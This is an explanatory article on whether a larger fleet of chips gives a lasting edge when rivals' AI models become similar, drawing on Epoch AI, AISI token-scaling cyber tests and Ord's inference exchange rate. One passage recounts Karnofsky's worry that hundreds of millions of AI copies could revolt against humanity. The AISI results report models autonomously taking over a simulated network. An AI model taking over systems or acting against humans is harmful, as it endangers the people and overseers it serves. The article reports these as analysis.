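# Inference compute as a lasting advantage when AI models become similar

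## Why the number of chips may matter more when models are alike

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model, rather than to train it. It became a subject of its own as the best models of different developers grew similar in ability, a trend researchers call convergence. Many people expect convergence to spread power, because when several companies and governments have comparable models (a condition called multipolarity), none of them can dominate the others by owning the best one. The opposing view is that a few actors would still be ahead, because running a model takes specialised chips and they hold most of them. They could run more copies of similar models, for longer and on more problems, than anyone else.

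### One file, many running copies

A language model is a collection of numbers called weights, often trillions of them. A developer sets the weights by training, in which thousands of linked chips process text and other data and adjust them until the model's output improves. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it almost for free. Some developers publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can run.

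Inference, or running the model, is a separate job that must be done again for every request. The chips hold the weights in memory and compute an answer one token at a time. A token is roughly a short word or a piece of a longer one, and the number of tokens is the usual measure of how much work a model has done. Since autumn 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, leading models have also written reasoning tokens, which they use to work through a problem before they answer. An agent is a running copy of a model that uses tools, such as a code editor or a browser, to carry out a task in many steps, so it uses far more tokens than a single reply. An actor's fleet is all the chips it can use at a given time, whether it owns or rents them.

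In *GATE* (2025), an economic model from the research institute Epoch AI of how AI automation might affect growth, training is a fixed cost and inference is a recurring one. Training produces weights that are "non-rival", meaning that, like a recipe, any number of people can use them at once without using them up. Inference is a recurring cost because each use takes computing power that no other job can have at that moment. In the model, more training mainly widens the range of tasks that AI can do, while more inference mainly raises the number of "digital workers" available to do them.

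More inference can also make a model somewhat better. A chess program finds better moves when it searches longer, and a language model solves more problems if it writes many attempts at each and keeps the best one. *GATE* treats the system as equivalent to a model trained with C × i^(1/m) units of computing power, where C is the computing power actually used for training, i is the factor by which inference per task goes up, and m is a constant that earlier research at Epoch AI puts between 1 and 2. With m at 2, a hundredfold increase in inference per task is equivalent to a tenfold larger training run. Most single techniques can trade one or two factors of ten at most, and combinations rarely more than a few, so more chips won't let a model do a task that is far too hard for it.

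Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, made an early version of the argument about chips in 2022, when he estimated how large a workforce the hardware behind a training run could support. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagined a system, arriving around 2036, that could do whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do. Starting from a report by Ajeya Cotra on the computing power such a system might need, he assumed 10^30 FLOP to train it (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and 10^14 FLOP per second to run one copy. At that rate, 10^30 FLOP would run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computing power again to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google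 or Intel, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky worried about a revolt by the AI copies themselves and said little about rivalry between their owners. He considered the hope that a balance of power among many owners would protect everyone, but replied that what counts is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. His arithmetic also applies to rival owners. It divides the available computing power by a guess at how much each copy needs, so if each copy needs ten times as much, the workforce is a tenth the size. Nvidia's H100, the chip commonly used as a unit for measuring fleets, does about 10^15 FLOP per second according to *GATE* and could run ten of Karnofsky's copies at full use.

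In 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, estimated a smaller number of faster AI workers. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful model could run "millions of instances" of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and he expected clusters of that size by about 2027. A million copies at those speeds would match 10 to 100 million people working at an ordinary pace. Amodei added that slow software and the physical world might limit the copies.

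### The argument in five steps

Estimates like these cover how much work one owner could get from one fleet of chips. Using them to support a claim about power between rivals requires a longer argument.

1. Rivals' models become similar. Methods spread, followers learn from leaders, and each further increase in training buys less, so nobody keeps a large lead in ability for long.
2. More inference compute yields more work or better work. Its owner can run more agents at once, or raise the token budget, the number of tokens a model may spend on one task.
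3. Fleets are unequal. Some developers, and the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies), command many times the chips of others who have a comparable model.
4. Rivals cannot soon buy, rent or economise their way to parity. Factories take time to expand, owners of chips need not lease them to competitors, and a trick that saves tokens for a small fleet usually saves them for a large one too.
5. The advantage renews itself. The larger fleet earns more money or does more research, and its owner turns both into more chips or better models.

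The full claim, that control concentrates again and stays concentrated, needs all five links in the argument to hold. If one fails, what remains of the claim depends on which one it is. If models do not become similar, their ability decides most contests, and a larger fleet of chips only amplifies it. If extra inference produces nothing of value, surplus chips sit idle. If rivals can rent the compute they lack, the advantage is real but brief. If the advantage does not renew itself, it may last for years but still fade.

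The quantity at stake, the compute advantage, is the extra work an actor can do because its fleet is larger than that of a rival with a similar model. A short formula captures most of it:

tasks per day = chips × tokens per chip per day ÷ tokens per task

The number of chips depends on money, supply and governments. Tokens per chip depend on the chip, the size of the model and the software that divides the chip among users. Tokens per task depend on how hard the task is and how efficiently the model solves it. A rival short of chips can still improve the last two, and most hopes of matching a larger fleet depend on doing so.

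A thousand agents seldom produce a thousand times the value of one, so counting tasks overstates the benefit of having more chips. People give the most valuable tasks to the first agents, later agents duplicate one another's work, and some work has to wait for an experiment or a human decision. A simple way to model this is to make the total value proportional to the number of tasks raised to a power below 1.

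The advantage of having more chips depends on how value grows with the number of tasks and how many tokens each task takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies have the same model, each chip produces 10 million tokens a day, and a routine task takes 1 million tokens. A company with 100,000 chips then completes 1 million tasks a day, and a company with a million chips completes 10 million. If value grows as the square root of the number of tasks, the larger company produces only about 3.2 times as much value. If instead the smaller company halves the tokens it needs per task, it completes 2 million tasks a day, and the larger company's lead in tasks falls from tenfold to fivefold.

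| Assumption | Lead of the tenfold fleet |
|---|---|
| Same tokens per task, routine work | 10 times the tasks |
| Same tokens per task, power of 0.5 | 3.2 times the value |
| Rival needs half the tokens, routine work | 5 times the tasks |
| Rival needs half the tokens, power of 0.5 | 2.2 times the value |

The power of 0.5 was chosen for convenience rather than measured. It should be close to 1 for customer service, since each customer pays separately for an answer, and may be well below 0.5 for a single research question. The advantage from saving tokens is also less secure than it looks, because the ratio returns to ten once the larger company learns the same technique.

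### Whether models become alike

All of this presupposes the first step, that rivals' models become similar. The most explicit theory of why they should comes from Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They compare two developers who begin level, each with a training budget of $1,000. The "meek" one stays at $1,000. The other raises its spending about 3.6-fold every year. Both gain from cheaper chips (1.4-fold a year) and from better training methods (2.8-fold a year). Ability enters as loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, and loss falls with effective computing power C along a curve from earlier research on training runs:

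loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of computing power can bring a developer below the constant 1.7. Both developers approach this limit, the richer one sooner, so the gap between them widens and then shrinks, even though the ratio of their computing power keeps growing indefinitely. With the default figures, the gap peaks a little over three years after the smaller budget was the state of the art. With an older and flatter estimate of the curve, it peaks after about ten years.

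Gundlach and colleagues also consider a user who only wants to run a model. They assume that this user has a fixed budget of one cent per million tokens and that the size of model it buys grows ninefold a year, based on the slowest available estimate of how fast prices fall. A model ten times as large corresponds to one trained with a hundred times the computing power, so this user closes the gap much faster than the small trainer does, and closes it completely once the budget covers the largest existing model.

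The evidence for the theory is thin, as Gundlach and colleagues admit. On the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, they compared the best model priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best at any price, and the two converged quickly. The training data fit the theory less well. Using the number of weights as a rough stand-in for training compute, they found that the gap between small and large models looked constant or even growing, but they called the data inconclusive. They also found that the larger developer's advantage lasts longer if a task needs several correct steps in a row, which matters for agents because their tasks consist almost entirely of such steps.

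They name two conditions under which the theory may fail. First, its curve describes models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text, but reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, and training on model-generated data can teach skills that are not in the text. Second, in a contest, an opponent who looks for the one situation a rival handles badly can turn a tiny average difference into a win, and in competitive games a player with exponentially growing computing power might keep pulling away.

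The first exception already looks important. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. The index measures test scores rather than loss, and other models can still stay close behind a faster-moving frontier. But the data since 2024 don't support the expectation that the frontier will flatten and let other models catch up.

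Gundlach and colleagues hopefully concluded that power would probably disperse to individuals, and doubted that capital alone could preserve a large advantage in the long run. Supporters of the argument about chips can accept the whole theory and still reject that conclusion, because the theory's curves compare the quality of one answer from each side and do not count the answers. A user with a budget of one cent per million tokens ends up with the same model as a hyperscaler, but runs one or two copies while the hyperscaler runs millions. The theory does challenge a different step in their argument. Gundlach and colleagues expect diminishing returns from inference as well, if it substitutes for training in the way *GATE* assumes. Using ever more tokens on each task would then stop being worthwhile fairly soon, and a large fleet would have to gain its advantage by doing more tasks.

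### How quickly leads disappear

The recent record fits the idea that leads are short. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI reported in 2026 that 17 models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, held first place from then through June 2026. Their median stay was about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that jumps from one leader to the next are now more frequent but smaller.

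The count of seventeen changes at the top overstates the rivalry a little, because Epoch AI includes score increases too small to distinguish from noise. It also includes cases where a company replaced its own model, as OpenAI did when o1 replaced o1-mini and GPT-5 replaced o3-pro. The scores are perhaps better evidence. In the June 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with margins of error of several points on each, so the two companies were level on this index. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 155.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 154.6. At 15 points a year, they were about five months behind.

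Open-weight models are especially important to the argument because they determine how capable a model an actor without its own frontier model can get for free. Epoch AI measured how far they lagged behind the best models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. When the test required the open-weight model to have a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months, and the average gap in scores was 8 points. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the lag had either stayed about the same or grown slightly.

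*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) updates the measurement to 3 December 2026, using an Artificial Analysis index that keeps a common scale over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days before that date. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Averages hide how the lag grows between releases and drops when a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that because no better open-weight model followed. Older releases also lagged by roughly two to six months: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

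A lag of this kind can be expressed, very roughly, as a need for more chips. The growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues use imply that the effective computing power behind the best model rises about fourteenfold a year, or about 2.4-fold in four months. By *GATE*'s exchange rate between training and inference compute, a follower four months behind would need between 2.4 and 5.8 times the inference compute per task to match the leader's quality. For a six-month lag, the range is 3.7 to 14. A follower with ten times the leader's chips would therefore still complete more tasks at that quality if it were four months behind, but might not if it were six months behind. This estimate assumes that the whole gap comes from training compute, that growth has continued at rates measured mostly before 2023, and that extra tokens can improve the weaker model's results enough. None of these assumptions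 is safe, but the estimate gives a rough sense of scale and suggests that a large chip fleet can matter even when the models are not equal.

For much ordinary work the lag may not matter. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a newsletter for investors and the chip industry, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue, and discussed the fear that models will become a commodity. The Japanese site @IT reported in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) that the analyst firm RedMonk argued that what matters is whether a model is good enough to be useful, and thought open-weight models had passed that point by April 2026, or by July at the latest. For tasks that these models already do well enough, the first step of the argument holds whatever happens at the frontier.

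### Sudden jumps and models that stay private

The gap between open-weight and closed models is larger on harder tasks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis, ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models at finding and exploiting software flaws, a level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. There are signs that the general gap is widening too. Late in 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the possible lag of Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight ones, at up to nine months. It also reported scores on Artificial Analysis's main index of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The nine months are a projection that depends on tighter chip rules and on closed developers' success in stopping distillation, the training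 of one model on another's output. The 18-point difference is also hard to interpret, because Artificial Analysis had just changed what the index tests. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind. Chinese models have trailed before and remained competitive. Epoch AI found that since 2023 they have lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a low of four and a high of 14.

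A seven-week median is also a poor guide to an exceptional model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could discover software vulnerabilities by itself, and that partners in a programme called Project Glasswing were already using it to find and fix bugs before any public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. The timing does not prove that the model found them. If it found a large share, then for some months a chosen group of organisations had an ability that others could not buy, and running a lesser model on any number of chips was not an obvious substitute. The count of changing leaders does not reflect this episode, and Epoch AI's table for that count lists an early version of Mythos Preview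 with no score.

The main weakness in the evidence for convergence is that rankings cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI gives two reasons why its four-month estimate may be too short: open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public tests, and the leading closed companies do not always release their best models. The second reason became more important in late 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic published mathematical results that weaken long-term confidence in two encryption standards but do not provide a practical attack. Unreleased Claude models produced the results, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*. In the same week, the company said that it had paused general release of new frontier models and delayed its next pretraining run (the first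 and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. Mathur (2026) reported this in *AI’s familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn’t for everyone*, with some scepticism about whether such promises hold.

The two measures have opposite effects. A delay in training gives followers time to catch up, which helps models converge. A pause in releases stops the public frontier from advancing, but the developer may keep using a stronger model internally, so rivals would judge their lag against a model that is no longer the developer's best.

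## What more tokens buy: UK cyber tests and open mathematics problems

The owner of a larger fleet can let each copy of a model work longer, but this is worth paying for only if the model does better on the same task with more tokens. In 2026 several groups tested whether it does by giving the same model larger token budgets.

### A simulated company network

The most detailed results come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, describes a test on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A model has to complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and no defenders try to stop it, so the test is easier than a real attack on a well-run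 company. Each run may use up to 100 million tokens, including both what the model reads and what it writes.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the network, finishing it in 3 of its 10 runs and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Anthropic then gave the institute a newer version of Mythos Preview, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished 3 of 10 runs on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. With only ten runs each, the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be luck, so these figures are weak evidence of which model is best.

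No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that none of the models could finish the network.

How far the gains continue is less certain. An earlier paper from the institute, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the tokens they used, with no sign of a plateau. The April version of Mythos Preview was still gaining steps at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to gain more beyond that. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), also from the institute, found that the newer version had levelled off before the 100-million-token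 limit. The paper counted a curve as flat if it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens over the last doubling, so the second 50 million tokens added almost nothing.

The newer version's score flattened at a high but imperfect level. The curve averages five runs of a single task, and a finished run can't gain any more steps. The tests measured improvement on this network only up to 100 million tokens, so any improvement beyond that is still a forecast.

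### What a doubling is worth

The institute also has a larger set of short cyber tasks, in which a model must find a weakness in a small system and retrieve hidden text. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. To illustrate the danger of small budgets, the institute describes a model whose success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling.

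If a model solves 30% of a set of tasks and gains 5.4 percentage points with each doubling of tokens, ten times the tokens per task would raise its success rate to about 48%, or 1.6 times as many solutions. Using the same tokens on ten times as many similar tasks, with the original budget for each, would produce ten times as many solutions. A developer with spare chips should therefore usually take on more tasks before using more tokens on each. Using more tokens per task makes sense when a particular task matters a great deal or when the supply of tasks runs out.

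Some tasks, however, are out of reach without a large token budget. AISI estimates how long a task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a human expert would need. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. For one slightly older model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. With twenty times the tokens, the models could therefore complete tasks six or seven times as long. The 14-hour figure is rough because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours.

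Small organisations can afford these budgets. At the 50-million-token limit, the average run in the March tests cost about $10 and the most expensive under $60, for models released up to November 2025. Making a hundred thousand such runs a day takes a large fleet, so on these tasks the compute advantage comes mostly from how many runs an actor can afford.

### Which work improves

The cyber tasks may be unusually favourable to larger budgets, because a model can tell at once whether an attempt worked. McFadyen and colleagues therefore gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger budgets than usual on five other tests and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table gives the average gain between the largest budget that evaluators normally use and the largest one in the study.

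| Test | Token budgets compared | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million and 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 and 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million and 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million and 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 and 10 million | 0.3 |

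The rows are not directly comparable because the token budgets grew by very different amounts. HealthBench's budget grew more than 600-fold and its scores barely moved, which is good evidence that extra tokens are of little use there. SWE-Bench Pro's budget less than doubled. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software tests together by about 25%, so extra tokens do help with software, but only up to a level that evaluators' usual budgets already reach. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

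How the runs ended helps explain the flat curves. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, between 92% and 100% of unsuccessful runs stopped because the model had begun to repeat essentially the same answer. Very few ran out of tokens. A model that keeps repeating an answer gains nothing from a larger budget unless it is told that the answer is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told after each one whether it was correct, and 9 points when it was not told.

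Extra tokens therefore help most where answers are easy to check. A computer can run a program's tests or check a formal proof line by line, but nobody can grade medical advice so quickly. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) suggested in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that inference would help most with tasks that people solve by methodical reasoning and tasks that take people a long time. The 2026 results fit this prediction fairly well, although scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions with short answers, also improved a great deal.

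McFadyen and colleagues also divided a fixed budget among ten shorter attempts and counted a success if any of them was right. The success rate rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. These gains depend on someone being able to pick out the right attempt, which is a strong assumption for medical advice.

Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. This slightly weakens the advantage of owning a large fleet of chips. Ten separate attempts can run in parallel on ten times the chips, but a model has to write a single long attempt mostly in sequence, so adding chips speeds it up far less.

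### Sixty-eight open problems

Unsolved mathematics problems are a harder test. On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

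Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on these terms in *FrontierMath Erdős*. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model released that September, solved 2 of 68 problems (3%). Easy checking evidently isn't enough by itself, since Lean conclusively checks whether each proof is correct and the model still failed on 66 problems.

GPT-6 Astra reportedly solved 5 of the problems across all attempts, at a cost of more than $220,000. A single pass through the set costs at most $20,400, so if the report is right, about eleven times the money bought two and a half times the solutions. In the simple model, where total value grows as a power of the work done, that power would be about 0.4. Five solved problems are far too few to estimate it reliably, and the total cost may include many failed attempts at problems that the model could not have solved on any budget. Still, each solution cost at least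 $44,000 across all attempts, against at most about $10,000 in the single pass, which suggests that the cost can rise steeply near the limit of a model's ability.

By late October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. The list mixes human work, different models and different budgets, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tokens. It does show that more of the problems could be solved than the 2 that one model solved for $300 a problem, but the price of solving the others was still unknown.

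### An exchange rate between training and inference

These tests measure what extra tokens do for a given model. Ord asked how such gains compare with those from training a bigger model, and gave a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A hundredfold increase in inference is two orders of magnitude. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 1.4, and 10^1.4 is about 25, so a model that uses 100 times the inference compute on a task should perform like one with about 25 times the pre-training. By the same rule, a developer would need about 27 times the inference on each task to match a rival whose pre-training was ten times larger.

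The 0.7 falls within the range of 0.5 to 1 that Ord took from earlier studies, which is also the range in *GATE*. Ord warned against relying on the formula because the benefit depends so much on the task. For HealthBench, the right coefficient would be close to zero. In a later version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord noted that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and that getting past such a plateau takes substantial research. He added that developers were making progress, with OpenAI's o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

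Ord applied the same reasoning to the first AI systems that can do a person's job. If a model's ability comes from pre-training, its owner can immediately deploy the millions of copies that Amodei estimates the training chips can run. If the ability comes from a hundredfold increase in inference, each copy needs 100 times as many chips, and the owner can handle only 1% as many tasks. Ord noted that one could equally describe the copies as 100 times slower, which might make them slower than a person.

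Each tenfold increase in inference may also raise the price of using the system by up to ten times, so the first human-level systems might for a while cost more than the people they could replace. Ord saw some benefit in this, since researchers could study such systems and governments could see them demonstrated before they changed the economy. He also thought open-weight models would matter less and smaller companies might find more room in the industry.

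This kind of scarcity makes the number of chips each developer owns matter more in competition. Suppose a developer has enough chips to run a million copies of a pre-trained model or 10,000 copies of the inference-heavy version, and a rival has a tenth as many chips. The developer can run ten times as many copies as the rival in either case. But it may not have enough good work for a million copies of the pre-trained model, in which case the rival's 100,000 would be nearly as useful. With 10,000 and 1,000 copies of the inference-heavy version, both would probably have important work left undone, so the developer would get ten times as much of it done.

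### Whether the curve ever flattens

Once extra tokens stop improving the results on a task, a large fleet helps only by running more tasks. Researchers disagree about how soon a model reaches that point.

In June 2026, Noam Brown, who helped develop OpenAI's first reasoning models, argued that the plateau in performance is very far off and moves further away as models get stronger. In his ICML 2026 talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he said that a single benchmark score doesn't show how much a model's ability depends on the compute it uses while working. He proposed that evaluators publish curves of performance against compute, and that developers' safety frameworks account for realistic use with very large budgets.

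Fernando Ruiloba Portilla was more sceptical in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), concluding that the best performance needs both training and inference. He wrote the analysis in August as a fellow of the technical governance programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international agreement to limit training compute and so has a stake in whether inference can get round such limits. He collected public test results from Artificial Analysis, sorted them by the number of tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each band. In every half-year period, scores rose more slowly as token use increased, and past some number of tokens they stopped rising. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given token budget.

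In one of his examples, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, while the larger models needed 111,300. The smaller models therefore used about 14 times as many tokens, a difference of about 1.2 orders of magnitude, though he gives it as 1.4 orders of magnitude.

The corrected figure of 1.2 makes inference a slightly better substitute for training than his 1.4 does. His figure agrees almost exactly with Ord's rule, under which 1.43 orders of magnitude of inference replace one of pre-training. At 1.2, a hundredfold increase in inference would be equivalent to nearly 50 times the training compute, about double Ord's 25. Both figures lie within the range in the earlier studies. The example depends on one score on one test, and on estimates of training compute, which developers of closed models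 mostly do not disclose.

Much of the disagreement with Brown disappears when the two claims are put in the same terms. AISI's finding that each doubling of tokens adds the same number of points means diminishing returns, since the second million tokens adds fewer points than the first. Such a curve can keep rising for as long as someone pays for more tokens, so returns can diminish in every period even if the plateau is very distant.

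Ruiloba Portilla and AISI also look at very different budgets. Ruiloba Portilla's data appear to give the total output for a whole run of a test, so 1.6 million tokens on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond would come to about 8,000 per question. AISI gave its models between 2.5 million and 100 million tokens for a single task. AISI also counts everything a model reads, including earlier work that an agent rereads repeatedly, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. Ruiloba Portilla's tests are mainly short-answer questions, on which a model cannot run code and see the result.

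He also acknowledges that most of his curves compare different models that happened to use different numbers of tokens. They leave out repeated attempts with a filter that keeps the best, which is one of the main ways to use a large fleet. When he compared low and high effort within each of two open-weight OpenAI models, more tokens usually raised the score. Per additional token, the larger model gained five times as much as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but less on a test of AI agents in customer service.

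His evidence partly supports Brown's view that the plateau moves to larger token budgets as models improve. On most of his tests, the number of tokens at which scores peaked grew over time. McFadyen and colleagues saw the same on FrontierMath, where the two oldest models levelled off early and later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. Epoch AI found that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, and made progress that earlier models could not. A human engineer would have needed weeks. The newer Mythos Preview's flat stretch on The Last Ones is evidence against Brown's view, but it comes from one task that the model had nearly mastered.

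Different tasks and budgets thus explain most of the disagreement. On short questions without feedback, gains level off with little compute, so a rival with few chips loses nothing by stopping there. On long tasks where the model can check its work as it goes, most published curves end while still rising, and Brown's "very far out" remains a guess about budgets that few people have tried. Ruiloba Portilla's finding about training compute holds in both cases. It implies a limit on how much a large fleet of chips can help a weaker model, but it matters little between rivals with similar models, which differ only in how much inference compute they can use.

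### A dearer task or a bigger one

Rising token use can mean that AI work is getting more expensive, or only that AI is doing more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the two by comparing the cost of the compute with what a person would charge for the same job. Suppose an agent uses 2 million tokens on a task that takes a person one hour. If its successor uses 40 million tokens on a 20-hour task, it still uses 2 million per human hour. If the successor uses 40 million tokens on the same one-hour task, perhaps because it succeeds more often that way, the compute cost per human hour is 20 times higher.

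Ord's point about scarce copies applies to the one-hour task that now takes 40 million tokens. On the 20-hour task, each chip does as much human-equivalent work as before, so the fleet can replace as many people as before.

Evidence from cyber and software tasks suggests that a good part of the growth comes from larger tasks. AISI took 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, and compared the time each takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it. Tokens grew as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needed 5 to 10 times as many tokens. As a rough guide, AISI says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These round numbers rise more steeply than its own fitted power allows, so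 they deserve little weight, and AISI has not yet published the full analysis. The 30 million tokens needed for The Last Ones would be 1.5 million for each of its 20 human hours.

At the prices in the March tests, this is far cheaper than human labour. Even if a 100-million-token run cost twice as much as the most expensive 50-million-token run, it would cost less than $120, compared with two and a half days of an expert's wages. Mythos Preview may cost more than those earlier models, and a success rate of 3 in 10 means paying for several runs to get one that works, but the total could still be well below the expert's pay. In this field, human-level AI work seems to have cost more than human work only briefly, if ever. The same comparison can't be made for the Erdős problems, because no one knows how many hours a mathematician would need.

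When inference makes an ability expensive, the high cost may not last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, agreed that for tasks a model can solve at all, spending more on inference often seems more efficient than further reinforcement learning, but objected that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls rapidly. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of achieving a given score on Artificial Analysis's main index falls by a median of 73 times a year. At that rate, a hundredfold cost burden would disappear in about 13 months. Another of his averages, which leaves out an outlier, is 27 times a year, at which rate it would take about 17 months. Prices fall partly because profit margins shrink, so the compute needed may fall more slowly than the price. On these figures, the owner of a large fleet of chips could run a new ability at scale for a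 year or two while others could hardly run it at all.

In a contest, there may be no fixed amount of work that is enough. After AISI's first results on Mythos Preview, Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, relayed Drew Breunig's argument that if a model keeps finding security flaws for as long as someone pays for more tokens, a defender has to spend more on finding them than its attackers do. Each side's useful budget then depends on the other's, and a larger fleet helps even where each additional token finds less than the last. The defender has one advantage that doesn't come from chips, which is that fixing a flaw wastes every token an attacker used to find it.

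## The United States and China: similar models, unequal chips

If what holds for one company also holds for an economy, a country with more chips should get more work out of AI than a rival with equally good models. Lennart Heim, who led research on compute at the American policy institute RAND, argued this in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, an April 2025 essay for a newsletter on China and technology. Three months earlier, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek had alarmed American politicians with a cheap model that came close to the best American ones.

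### Heim's argument

Heim expected Chinese developers to match American models within the year. He feared that Washington would overreact because it judged the contest by model rankings, and he wanted it to look at the number of chips instead.

He had to explain how China could build competitive models at all, since the United States had restricted exports of its best AI chips there since 2022. He compared chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many units, each unit costs more, and it has no spare line for trying something new. A competitor with ten factories spreads its fixed costs over a much larger output. A country with few chips can likewise gather enough of them for one training run, and even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their leading models. But with a chip shortage,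 fewer companies reach the frontier, they train fewer models at a time, and they serve fewer customers at home and abroad.

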